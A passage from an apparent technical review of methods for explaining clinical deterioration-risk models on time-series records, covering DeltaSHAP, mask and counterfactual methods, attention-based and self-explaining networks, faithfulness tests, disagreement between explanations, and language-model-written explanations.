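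The calculations so far compared the patient with a typical one. The reference input can instead be the same patient's readings from six hours ago. Suppose the patient was already breathing just as fast then but had normal blood pressure, so the risk was 0.15. Putting in the current breathing rate changes nothing, whether it is done before or after the blood pressure is changed. The current blood pressure raises the risk to 0.50.

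| Reference input | Risk at the reference | Share of breathing | Share of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ward patient | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Same patient six hours ago | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |

Both rows are correct. The risk is high because of breathing and blood pressure, and it has risen because of blood pressure alone. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would also give breathing nothing if they used the earlier readings, because breathing has not changed. A physician called to the bedside will usually want to know about the rise, but a screen that explained only the rise would hide the importance of breathing. Blood pressure's share went up from 0.25 to 0.35 because the patient was already breathing fast. The same fall in pressure would have added only 0.15 in somebody who wasn't.

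Choosing a reference is easier for photographs than for vital signs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral input for which the prediction is near zero, such as a black image. Vital signs have no equivalent, because a pulse of zero means cardiac arrest. Developers often rescale each variable so that its average is zero. A reference of zero then represents an average patient, who may not be a suitable reference for anyone on a cardiac ward.

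Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, present a method that uses the patient's own recent readings as the reference. (AITRICS, a company, supported the work.) They point out that a risk of 40% means something quite different for a patient who was at 10% than for one who was at 70%. DeltaSHAP works like this:

1. Calculate the risk from all readings up to now.
2. Take out the newest readings, put the previous value of each variable in their place, and calculate the risk again.
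3. Subtract the second risk from the first. This is the change to explain.
4. Starting from the older values, put the newest readings back one at a time in random order, and record how much each one changes the risk.
5. Repeat step 4 for 25 random orders and average the results. Then rescale the shares so that they sum to the change. (They should already do so, because the steps in any one order add up to it.)

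Only variables that staff have just measured get a share, which keeps the calculation small. Five new vital signs have only 120 possible orders, and Kim and colleagues report that the calculation takes about 0.02 seconds. Shares can be positive or negative, so an oxygen saturation that has recovered is shown as lowering the risk.

If staff measured the invented patient's breathing and blood pressure again just now, DeltaSHAP would give 0 to breathing and 0.35 to pressure, as in the second row of the table. But it compares each set of readings only with the one before. If a patient's systolic pressure fell from 138 to 112 in a dozen small steps, each update would give blood pressure a small share, and none would show the total fall of 26. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss delayed effects. The remedy is to use an earlier reference, such as the last nursing round or the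 start of the shift, and the Shapley arithmetic works just as well.

The change in step 3 also differs slightly from the change a nurse sees on the screen, because the risk displayed an hour ago was computed from a slightly older stretch of the record. If a model uses the highest respiration rate of the past 24 hours, as eCARTv5 does, a reading of 26 at 19:40 stops counting at 19:40 the next day, and the risk may drop. DeltaSHAP would not attribute this drop to anything, because it did not come from a new reading.

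### Finding the readings that matter most

A record of several days contains thousands of readings, and dividing the risk among them all can produce a long list of tiny shares. A mask is an alternative. It looks for a small set of readings that is enough to reproduce the prediction. In Dynamask, a method by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, every reading gets a number m between 0 and 1, and the method blends the reading with an average of its neighbours in time:

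blended reading = m × real reading + (1 − m) × average of nearby readings

Suppose a patient's breathing rate was 18, then 26, then 18. If m is 1 for the middle reading, the model gets 26, and if m is 0, it gets the average of the three readings, 20.7. If the predicted risk barely changes with 20.7, the reading of 26 wasn't important and m can stay at 0. Crabbé and van der Schaar use neighbouring readings because a model may react to a sequence, such as two falls in a row, and a method that treats every hour as a separate input would miss this.

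A computer adjusts all the values of m together to make this sum as small as possible:

error + λ₁ × size penalty + λ₂ × jump penalty

The error is the difference between the original prediction and the one from the blended record. The size penalty pushes the mask towards keeping a fixed fraction of the readings, say 5%, and setting m to 0 for the rest. The jump penalty discourages abrupt changes in m from one hour to the next. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The user can raise the fraction gradually to see readings appear in order of importance, or look for the smallest fraction that keeps the error below a chosen limit.

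Local averages can be a poor substitute when a pattern repeats. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, gives the example of a series with regular spikes followed by one larger spike. An ordinary spike in the middle probably doesn't matter, but averaging it away leaves a gap in the rhythm, and if the model reacts to the gap, the method will wrongly mark the spike as important. A patient whose pulse rises at every physiotherapy session could produce such a series. Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, trains a small neural network to produce the substitute values, along with the mask:

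blended reading = m × real reading + (1 − m) × network's substitute

The network could copy the real readings as its substitutes, so that m could be 0 everywhere and the explanation would be empty. Enguehard therefore adds a penalty on the size of the substitutes, which pulls them towards zero unless other values are needed for the prediction.

Masks have two weaknesses at the bedside. The number m doesn't show whether a reading raised or lowered the predicted risk. And if two readings carry the same information, such as two low blood pressures an hour apart, the mask may keep one and drop the other, so the model may have used a reading that the explanation leaves out.

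Feature Importance in Time (FIT), by Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, instead measures how far each new reading accounts for a shift in the prediction:

importance of a new reading = KL(risk now, risk before) − KL(risk now, risk with only that new reading)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Suppose both signs in the example are new, so the risk has jumped from 0.05 to 0.50. KL(0.50, 0.05) is 0.83. With only the new breathing rate, the risk would be 0.15, and KL(0.50, 0.15) is 0.34, so breathing gets 0.83 − 0.34 = 0.49. The same calculation gives blood pressure 0.83 − 0.22 = 0.61. The ranking is the same as with Shapley values, but the numbers are not shares of the risk, and a nurse would find a score of 0.61 hard to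 use.

To estimate the risk with only one new reading, FIT fills in the others with plausible values. A second model, trained on past patients, draws these values given the patient's history and the reading that is kept, and FIT averages the predictions over many draws. The scores don't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. A fall in predicted risk from 0.50 to 0.05 also produces positive scores, and a negative score means only that the reading alone would have moved the prediction further from its final value. Kim and colleagues object to this and to the computation the second model requires. They describe a successor, WinIT, which also counts a reading's effect on later predictions but has the same two drawbacks.

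### Using a network's attention weights

For each time step, a transformer calculates a set of attention weights that control how much it draws on every other step. A weight of 0.6 on the 14:00 readings does not necessarily mean that those readings mattered most to the prediction, because a network can attend to a reading and then make no use of it. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite work by Jain and Wallace, who changed attention weights substantially without changing the predictions.

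Hila Chefer and colleagues addressed this by multiplying each weight by the slope of the prediction with respect to that weight. A transformer has several sets of weights, known as heads, working side by side in each layer. A common form of the calculation is:

weighted attention = average over heads of max(0, attention weight × slope)

If the 14:00 readings have a weight of 0.6 and a slope of 0, their credit is 0. If the 11:00 readings have a weight of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5, their credit is 0.1. The method then carries this credit from layer to layer, so what 11:00 receives in one layer passes to whatever 11:00 drew on in the layer before. Because the method sets negative products to zero, the explanation leaves out readings that lowered the predicted risk, which a nurse may need to judge whether a treatment is working.

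Fan and colleagues found this method about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. The method works only for networks with attention, but developers can add an attention layer to other networks. When Fan and colleagues added one, the AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.958 to 0.944.

### Showing what would have cancelled the alert

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide the risk at all. It shows the nurse a similar record that would not have raised the alert. One method for this is CoMTE, by Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*. They built it to diagnose faults in supercomputers, but the search would be the same for patients:

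1. Find the past patients most similar to this one whom the model correctly predicted would not deteriorate.
2. Take one of them, and try replacing each of the current patient's variables in turn with that person's whole series for the same variable.
3. Keep the replacement that lowers the risk most, then repeat with the remaining variables until the risk is low enough.
4. Do the same for the other similar patients, and show the best result.

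The best result is the one that minimises this sum, where p is the probability of the wanted outcome, here that the patient does not deteriorate:

(max(0, 0.95 − p))² + λ × max(0, number of replaced variables − 3)

The method aims for a probability of at least 0.95 and doesn't penalise explanations with up to three variables. Ates and colleagues prove that finding the best explanation exactly is too hard in general, so they replace one variable at a time. With 97 variables and three replacements, this takes 97 + 96 + 95 = 288 predictions for each similar patient.

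The result depends on the target. If the alert in the two-sign example fires at a risk of 0.30, a normal breathing rate would cancel it by lowering the risk to 0.20, and a normal blood pressure would cancel it by lowering the risk to 0.15. A nurse shown only one of these changes would not know that the other would also cancel the alert. If the target is a 0.95 probability of no deterioration, as in CoMTE, both signs have to be normal.

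Ates and colleagues use series from real cases because invented ones may be impossible. Each series is therefore realistic, but the combination may not be. If CoMTE takes the diastolic pressure from another patient and leaves the systolic, the diastolic could be higher than the systolic, which never happens in a living person. *M-CELS* (2024) criticises CoMTE for replacing a whole series when changing a few hours might be enough. Its method first works out which parts of the record matter most and changes only those.

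Later methods generate new series with neural networks. According to Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *GenFacts*, existing methods for multivariate series often produce counterfactuals that are implausible or don't change the prediction. Their method did better, but they tested it on radar recordings of gestures and on handwriting, so it is hard to know how well it would work for blood pressure. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (2022) adds the sensible requirement that a counterfactual should change only inputs that can change, since it doesn't help a clinician to know that the alert would not have fired if the patient were 50.

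A rule-based explanation approaches the same question from the other side, by listing conditions that keep the prediction as it is. The best-known method is Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions such as "systolic pressure below 100". For each candidate rule, it generates many records that meet the conditions and have other patients' values for everything else, and measures how often the model's output stays the same:

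precision of a rule = share of records meeting the rule for which the model gives the same output

The method stops when precision is high enough, typically 95%, and selects the rule that covers the most patients. In the example, low pressure alone gives a risk of 0.20 and no alert, so the rule must be "fast breathing and low pressure". The counterfactual is shorter because undoing either condition cancels the alert.

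Rules are easy to read aloud on the phone, but they work best for clear cases. When the risk is only just above the threshold, small changes in many inputs could cancel the alert, so the rule may need so many conditions that it fits only that patient. Rules also need inputs that make sense as conditions, such as "highest respiration rate in the past 24 hours above 24" rather than the reading at one particular minute.

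### Models that produce their own explanations

The methods above are all post hoc. Some developers instead design a neural network so that its internal weights serve as the explanation. GARLIC (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example for intensive care.

The network first fills gaps in the record. It lets the last measured value fade towards the average for that variable:

filled-in value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average value, where γ = exp(−max(0, w × time since last value + b))

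The network learns w and b separately for each variable, so a lactate reading can fade faster or slower than a temperature reading. If the last lactate was 4.0, the average is 2.0 and γ has fallen to 0.5, the filled-in value is 3.0. The network also receives a flag that marks the value as filled in.

Next, the network updates each variable using its own recent hours, through attention, and other variables, through a learned table of links. For example, it might use pulse to update blood pressure. It then weighs the variables against one another at each hour, and finally weighs the hours. RETAIN, an older design from 2016, also has weights for hours and variables. IMV-LSTM, also older, weighs the variables only after summarising each one over time, which Wang and colleagues think can hide a brief change.

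GARLIC explains a prediction by working backwards through these weights. If the network gave 14:00 a weight of 0.3, and blood pressure a weight of 0.5 at that hour, blood pressure at 14:00 gets a credit of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Some of this credit then moves to the variables and earlier hours that fed into the blood pressure value. Wang and colleagues write that they spread any credit for an hour with no reading evenly over the hours in which staff measured that variable, but the formula they print leaves the spread-out credit on the hours without readings. Spreading credit evenly is a crude approximation, since a filled-in lactate value at 15:00 comes mostly from the last real test, not from yesterday's.

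GARLIC predicted death in hospital with AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.901 on two datasets, and sepsis with an AUROC of 0.910 on a third. Each score was about 0.01 higher than that of the best of 15 competitors. RETAIN scored 0.831, 0.824 and 0.781, respectively. In one patient who developed sepsis, the credit GARLIC assigned peaked after the 12th hour, when blood pressure and bicarbonate were falling and pulse and creatinine were rising.

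GARLIC is not interpretable in the sense that NEWS2 is, though, because nobody could follow its whole calculation. The backward trace uses the attention weights and the table of links but leaves out other parts of the network, including the layers that transform each variable and the one that carries information from hour to hour. The trace could therefore misrepresent the calculation, as a post hoc method could, and it needs the same tests. An additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues trained for pneumonia avoids this problem because its curves and pair terms are the whole calculation. GARLIC also does not yet use age or existing illnesses, and it cannot handle a live stream of readings or stays of arbitrary length, so a hospital could not use it in its current form.

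### Measurements that nobody took

Most of these methods replace some of the patient's values, and the software has already filled in many of the values in a clinical record. Suppose that the woman recovering from bowel surgery had a lactate of 2.4 at noon, and that the model still uses it at 3 a.m. An explanation that lists "lactate 2.4" among the reasons is faithful to the model, but the nurse could easily mistake it for a current result. The screen should show when staff took the measurement, which is easy to add but is not part of any of the formulas.

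If the model also has a flag for missing lactate, the method must change the value and the flag together. Otherwise the model receives either an unmeasured value labelled as measured or a real result labelled as missing, and neither combination occurs in the training data.

A test that staff never ordered causes a different problem. Lundberg and Lee's second condition gives no share to an absent input. But the model may have lowered its risk estimate because nobody ordered a lactate test, and a developer who treats lactate as absent will not see this. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs the flag that marks the test as missing to count as an input with its own share. DeltaSHAP would also miss this effect, because it credits only new measurements.

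### Variables that move together

Systolic and diastolic pressure usually fall together. Suppose a model uses only systolic pressure, and predicts a risk of 0.05 when it is normal and 0.25 when it is low. If both of a patient's pressures are low, how much of the increase in risk should an explanation attribute to diastolic pressure?

There are two ways to calculate the risk when the diastolic pressure is known but the systolic is not. The marginal approach fills in the systolic from patients in general, which gives a risk of 0.05 and a share of 0 for the diastolic. The conditional approach fills in a systolic that is likely for someone with this diastolic. That systolic will be low, so the risk is 0.25, and the Shapley calculation then gives 0.10 to each pressure, although the model does not use the diastolic.

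The marginal answer is better for an auditor, who needs to know what the model uses. The conditional answer shows a clinician which facts about the patient carry information about the risk, but it can hide a fault, because some of the credit for an input the model shouldn't be using may go to an input it ignores. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the conditional way but, for practicality, mostly calculate it as if the inputs were independent, which amounts to the marginal approach. Two products could therefore both offer SHAP values and give different reasons for the same alert.

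### Patients who could not exist

The marginal approach can create impossible patients, for example by combining a systolic pressure of 85 with another patient's diastolic of 90. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that Shapley calculations use combinations very different from anything in the training data, and suspect that this distorts the results. In stress tests by Pias and colleagues, models responded erratically to unusual combinations of vital signs. An explanation that averages over thousands of such combinations may describe how the model treats impossible patients rather than real ones.

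This problem is worse in a time series because each reading also depends on earlier ones. A pulse that goes from 118 to 72 and back to 120 within two hours is odd even though each value is ordinary. *DynSHAP* (2026) shows that filling in removed values from the rest of the patient's trajectory gives more realistic series than the marginal approach. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that learned masks have a similar problem, because their substitute values may be unlike real data or may not represent a different outcome. Its method trains the substitutes to resemble data from patients with the opposite prediction.

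Generating realistic substitute values usually requires a second model, whose errors affect the explanation. For example, a model trained on intensive care data might fill in values typical of a ventilated patient for someone on an ordinary ward. Carrying the last reading forward, as DeltaSHAP does, avoids the second model and produces data that resemble the records the prediction model was trained on. However, this method cannot supply a typical patient's values for comparison, so it can help explain why the risk has risen but not why it is high.

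### A new map for every prediction

A system that recalculates the risk every few minutes needs a new explanation each time. For the seven-day records that Yadav and Subbian used, one explanation is a map with a number for each of the 465,696 values. Most gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods produce one map at each of the 2,016 time steps, or nearly 940 million numbers for one patient. Yadav and Subbian point out that there is no agreed way to combine the maps. Averaging them would blur a sudden change, and showing only the latest map would hide a gradual one.

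Methods like Dynamask, ExtremalMask and FIT produce a single map for the whole stay, which is partly why Yadav and Subbian favour learned masks. But a single map doesn't show a nurse why the risk rose at a particular time, such as 3 a.m. *DynSurvX* instead makes each explanation smaller. It first calculates one Shapley share for a variable's whole trajectory, then divides the trajectory into intervals and calculates a share for each. A nurse might see that blood pressure accounts for most of the risk, and then that the past four hours account for most of blood pressure's share.

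Yadav and Subbian also found that the gradient and SHAP maps attributed nearly all of each prediction to the current time step. They consider this a failure, because clinicians want to know which early signs preceded the organ failure. But the model may equally rely on the latest values, in which case the maps are accurate. When a patient is already in circulatory failure and readings arrive every five minutes, the latest values contain most of what the model needs.

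A clearer fault was that maps from several occlusion and ablation methods gave credit to readings taken after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian had built their model to ignore later readings, so replacing one should have changed nothing, and the error probably lies in the software or its settings. Dynamask can bring in later readings in another way, because its usual average includes them. Crabbé and van der Schaar also provide a version that averages only past readings, which a hospital must use to explain live predictions because the later readings don't exist yet.

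## Computational tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Yadav and Subbian knew that maps crediting later readings were wrong, because their model could not use those readings. Researchers can rarely check an explanation this conclusively. Anyone can work out the correct explanation of a NEWS2 score without software, but there is no definitive record of which inputs a modern neural network relied on, as Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING*.

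Researchers can plant a signal in artificial data and check whether the explanation finds it. But the network may have learned to use something else, so an explanation that misses the signal could be correct. Researchers can also delete the readings an explanation ranks highest from real records and see whether the model makes more mistakes. This test can mislead when the model relies on a shortcut, because deleting the shortcut may improve the predictions and make a faithful explanation look useless. Jang and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much the prediction changes, whatever happened to the patient.

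### Replacing readings and rerunning the model

Two common measures compare the original prediction with the prediction for an altered record:

comprehensiveness = f(patient) − f(patient without the readings that the explanation ranks highest)

sufficiency = f(patient) − f(patient with only those readings)

If an explanation is faithful, removing its top readings should lower the predicted risk substantially (high comprehensiveness), and removing all the other readings should barely change it (low sufficiency). Fan and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency).

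Suppose the hypothetical patient with fast breathing and low blood pressure, whose predicted risk is 0.50, also has a temperature reading that the model ignores. Suppose too that an explanation may name only one reading, and that removing a reading means replacing it with a normal value.

| Reading the explanation names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.245 |
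| Breathing | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.195 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| One of the three at random (average) | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.147 |

The last row is a random baseline, which a method must beat to be useful. Removing almost anything from a record changes the prediction a little, so a method's score is meaningful only when compared with the score for removing readings at random. That random score is usually close to zero, because a real record has thousands of readings and most of them barely affect the prediction.

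The altered record may describe a patient who could not exist, a problem that many explanation methods share. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tried three ways of removing a reading. They deleted it, replaced it with the median from the training data, or replaced it with the same patient's nearest reading of the same variable. They rely mainly on the last, which gives the most realistic records. But if a patient's blood pressure has been low for hours, the nearest reading is low too, so blood pressure may hardly seem to matter in the test.

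### Six methods on three hospital tasks

Fan and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of explanation methods for models of hospital records. Using MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, they trained three neural networks to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One network processes the record in time order, another adds an attention layer to that network, and the third is a transformer. For each of the nine combinations of network and task, they explained about 1,000 predictions and compared the methods with a random ranking and with one another.

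| Method | Pairs in which it beat random | Pairs in which it beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

GIM is a gradient method that its developers tuned for language models. Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so it applied to only six pairs.

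LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to random attributions in three of nine pairs. If each pair were a fair coin toss, a method no better than random would still win six or more about a quarter of the time, and all nine about once in 500 tries. So the result gives little reason to trust either method on a new hospital model.

All three cases in which another method beat DeepLIFT involved networks with attention. When one input changes, an attention layer can shift weight to other inputs and partly hide the effect, and Fan and colleagues think DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer calculation handles this poorly. LIME may have failed because they gave it only 200 altered records per prediction. More records would probably help, but LIME was already slow. SHAP was even slower and usually less faithful than Integrated Gradients, which was faster than both.

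The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, without vital signs, so the ranking may differ for a ward alarm. Counting wins also doesn't show how large they were. None of these results apply directly to boosted trees like eCARTv5.

### When the test itself is biased

Tests that remove several readings at once can favor a worse explanation, because some readings raise the predicted risk and others lower it. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.40. Low blood pressure adds 0.20, a recovering oxygen saturation subtracts 0.20, and a slightly high temperature and pulse add 0.03 and 0.02. A good explanation ranks pressure and saturation first, but removing both leaves the risk at 0.40, so the explanation scores zero. A bad explanation that ranks temperature and pulse first scores 0.05, because removing them lowers the risk to 0.35.

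Jang and colleagues propose removing the readings one at a time and adding up the sizes of the changes. The good explanation then scores 0.40 and the bad one 0.05. They compared the two kinds of test on a model that predicts death in intensive care, using MIMIC-III:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% of readings together (lower is better) | Total change after removing 50 readings one by one (higher is better) |
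|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, largest shares first | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by sign | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING, their own method | 97.5% | 0.366 |

ExtremalMask does better than the usual form of Integrated Gradients on one test and clearly worse on the other. Integrated Gradients gives the best result in the middle column when the same scores are ranked by sign, so that readings that push the prediction in the same direction are removed together.

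This casts some doubt on the narrow win for gradient-weighted attention in the comparison by Fan and colleagues. That method sets negative contributions to zero, so its top readings all push the prediction in the same direction, and a test that removes them together favours such readings. Its lead over random is much less likely to be an artefact of the test.

The one-at-a-time test also has a weakness, because it counts every change in the prediction as evidence of importance, while each removal makes the record more unusual. The models that Pias and colleagues tested responded erratically to unusual records, so a high total may partly reflect an unstable model. Jang and colleagues designed both the test and the method that does best on it, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with AITRICS, the company that supported DeltaSHAP.

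Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked tests of this kind on synthetic data where they knew the location of the pattern that separated the classes. They generated noisy series of 150 time steps, each with one planted pattern, such as a shift in level, a brief pulse or a trend. They then trained two types of network to distinguish two classes that differed only in the pattern's strength or duration. They scored gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion in two ways. One score measured how well the highest attributions overlapped with the planted pattern. The other measured how much faster the prediction degraded when they replaced the top-ranked time steps rather than the bottom-ranked ones. The two scores often conflicted and were only weakly correlated.

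Faithfulness tests and planted signals measure different things, so a method may do well on one but not the other, and it isn't obvious which score to believe. For example, a network may need only the first half of a long planted pulse to recognise it. A faithful explanation would then highlight that half and score badly on overlap with the whole pulse.

The scores also differed between the two classes, even though both contained the same kind of pattern. The overlap was better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that a test can favour a class if the network associates the replacement value with that class. Such an association is likely in hospital data. If a developer rescales each variable so that its average is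 zero, replacing a reading with zero makes a sick patient look healthier but hardly changes a stable one. Stable patients far outnumber the others, so an average faithfulness score mostly describes explanations that no nurse will see. A hospital should run the test separately on patients whose risk crossed the alert threshold.

### Smooth maps and faithful maps

Yadav and Subbian instead judged explanations by whether they looked like the course of an illness. Their network predicted every five minutes whether a patient would go into circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. They defined circulatory failure as lactate above 2 mmol/L with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that supports the circulation. The network was accurate (AUROC 0.97). They applied 14 explanation methods to it and inspected the resulting maps for two patients who had complete seven-day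 records and more than one episode of failure.

They had other complaints. Altering one value at a time gave maps that resembled random noise, and FIT's maps changed abruptly. A version of Integrated Gradients for time series put most of the credit on one or two variables at a nearly constant level, which did not show what had triggered the failure. RETAIN's attributions became strong only after the failure had begun.

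The comparison of adjacent steps is weaker evidence than it appears. The prediction task covers only patients who are not yet in circulatory failure, but Yadav and Subbian took their pairs of steps from periods when both patients were already in failure. The network may not have been trained on such periods, so its calculation could easily change erratically from one step to the next.

They recommend Dynamask and ExtremalMask, whose maps were smoother and showed stronger attributions as the failure approached. But they acknowledge that these methods are designed to produce smooth maps. Dynamask penalizes jumps, so it would tend to produce a smooth map even if the network's reliance on the readings changed abruptly from one to the next. The stronger attributions before the failure are more interesting, but judging two patients' maps by eye can't show whether the network relied on those readings.

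Mask methods have done less well when researchers measured faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues tested Dynamask and other methods on five networks that predicted death, readmission or a long stay from 48 hours of intensive care data. They averaged the change in the prediction as they replaced more and more of the top-ranked readings. Depending on the network, the average was 0.012 to 0.034 for Dynamask, 0.031 to 0.067 for Integrated Gradients and 0.002 to 0.007 for a random ranking. Integrated Gradients did better than Dynamask on every network. These networks made one prediction per stay, so Dynamask might do better on a live alarm, but its sensible-looking maps are not enough reason to assume so.

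Yadav and Subbian intend the maps for developers debugging a model, not for the bedside. This makes the preference for smooth maps harder to defend, because a developer needs to know if the network jumps between variables every five minutes.

### Two explanations of the same alert

Even explanation methods that are faithful to the model can give a nurse different reasons for the same prediction, because they use different rules to divide risk that several inputs share. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens on ordinary wards. The 2024 journal version describes the methods in its title as "untrustworthy but could be useful".

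In one preprint, researchers trained models on records from a Brisbane hospital to predict whether a patient would have a "red flag" in the next eight hours, meaning a reading bad enough to set off the hospital's deterioration alert. They explained a boosted-tree model with SHAP, and a neural network with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which divides up the output of each artificial neuron in turn. The preprint reports that the explanations agreed on the top factor for 84% of patients, on the top two for 20%, and on the top three for fewer than 3%.

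The 84% agreement is hard to reconcile with other figures in the preprint. Length of stay was the top factor for 37% of correctly predicted cases in one explanation and 2.7% in another, so the two explanations could agree on at most about 66% of cases if both covered the same patients. Agreement also fell to 82% when Brankovic and colleagues counted any two measures of the same vital sign as a match, even though a looser rule should raise it. The low agreement on the top three factors matters more in practice, since a screen would probably list at least three. But the measure is strict, because replacing systolic with diastolic pressure in one list counts as a disagreement.

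Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the boosted trees and the neural network are different models. They may rely on different readings, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. Only the SHAP and Deep Taylor explanations of the neural network describe the same calculation. Averaged over all patients in one run, they gave the same five inputs in different orders: oxygen saturation, length of stay, systolic pressure, the number of recorded vital signs and the oxygen flow rate. SHAP ranked saturation first, while Deep Taylor ranked the number of recorded vital signs first. That number partly reflects how worried the staff were, so the difference matters to a safety team looking for shortcuts.

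*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, a companion paper by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, discusses why explanations diverge. Vital signs depend on one another, so one model may detect a problem from the breathing rate and another from the oxygen saturation. Records also contain errors and leave out relevant facts. Models are trained only to reduce prediction error, so nothing in training steers them towards the readings a doctor would choose. A nurse who sees only one of two lists misses little if both point to the same failing lung, but a lot if one points to the lungs and the other to the length of stay.

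When a model correctly predicted a red flag, Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether the top factor in the explanation matched the measurement that the hospital's system later recorded, independently of the model, as the trigger. The two matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on the boosted trees, 69% for SHAP on the neural network and 73% for Deep Taylor. When they left out cases in which the top factor was administrative, such as length of stay, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80% for all three.

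This is a good test of whether an explanation directs a nurse to the vital sign that is about to become abnormal, but not of whether the explanation is true to the model. If the boosted trees did rely on length of stay, SHAP correctly showed it, and the 48% reflects a weakness in the model. The comparison also needs a baseline. Saturation ranks high in nearly every list, and if it sets off most red flags, an "explanation" that always named saturation would match most of the time. The test also covers only correct predictions, while most alerts on a ward are false.

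Brankovic and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these explanations to choose a treatment until different methods agree and changing the inputs has the predicted effect on real patients. They think an explanation that is right half the time could still help a clinician who knows little about the patient. That may be true for a doctor covering several wards at night, if she treats the explanation as a suggestion of what to check.

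### Grouping readings into clinical concepts

A list of separate readings is an awkward unit for a clinician, who would rather hear about "worsening shock since midnight" than about nine blood pressures and a lactate. Yeo and colleagues try to find such units inside the network. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal numbers from a dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. It works like this:

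1. Run past patients through the finished prediction network and save its internal numbers for each variable at each time.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild those numbers from 1,280 patterns. Each pattern has a short list of variables and up to four time windows in which it is active.
3. Train a selector to choose the patterns and windows that best reproduce the network's prediction for each patient.
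4. Ask a language model to name each pattern after showing it the records of patients in whom the pattern was strongest.

On four of the five networks, the selected patterns were more faithful than the explanations from any competing method, scoring 0.043 to 0.097 on the measure where Dynamask scored 0.012 to 0.034. Part of the advantage may come from the selector's training, which rewards it for choosing patterns whose removal changes the prediction. On the fifth network, the patterns scored 0.016, against 0.067 for Integrated Gradients, because that network's design does not keep the variables separate enough for the method to work. A hospital therefore could not assume that the method would suit its own model.

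Yeo and colleagues found that removing the time windows and the grouping by organ system made the patterns much harder to interpret but barely changed their faithfulness. Removing the short variable lists reduced faithfulness by 58% to 75%. Four clinicians rated 30 of the pattern names as plausible, averaging 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, but they were judging whether the name suited the pattern, not whether the network used the pattern.

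Retraining the whole system gave patterns that shared about 77% of their variables with the originals. The patterns are fairly stable, but two hospitals following the same procedure could still get somewhat different ones for the same network.

### Explanations that a language model writes

Language models can turn a list of attributions into a paragraph, which is easier to read, including aloud over the phone. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict death among intensive care patients with acute heart failure. The models use 18 summary values, nearly all from the first 24 hours, plus information from a standard vocabulary of medical terms. The language model receives the SHAP values, the patient's clinical notes, danger thresholds the researchers compiled from published studies, and related medical terms.

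In their example, the text says the low oxygen saturation probably reflects fluid in the lungs, links the blood urea and low urine output to kidney trouble, and recommends closer monitoring and more breathing support. A doctor might well agree, but the risk model wasn't given the notes or the thresholds, and it didn't diagnose fluid in the lungs. The closing paragraph mixes what drove the prediction with what the language model found or inferred elsewhere, and the prompt instructs it not to mention SHAP or the model's internal workings. Someone who reads only that paragraph can't tell which parts explain the score.

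A second language model then graded the text from 0 to 1. Over 30 repeats with the same patient data, the paragraphs averaged 0.807, against 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. The gap came almost entirely from how helpful the text seemed:

| What the judge rated | SHAP as plain text | Language model's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
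| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

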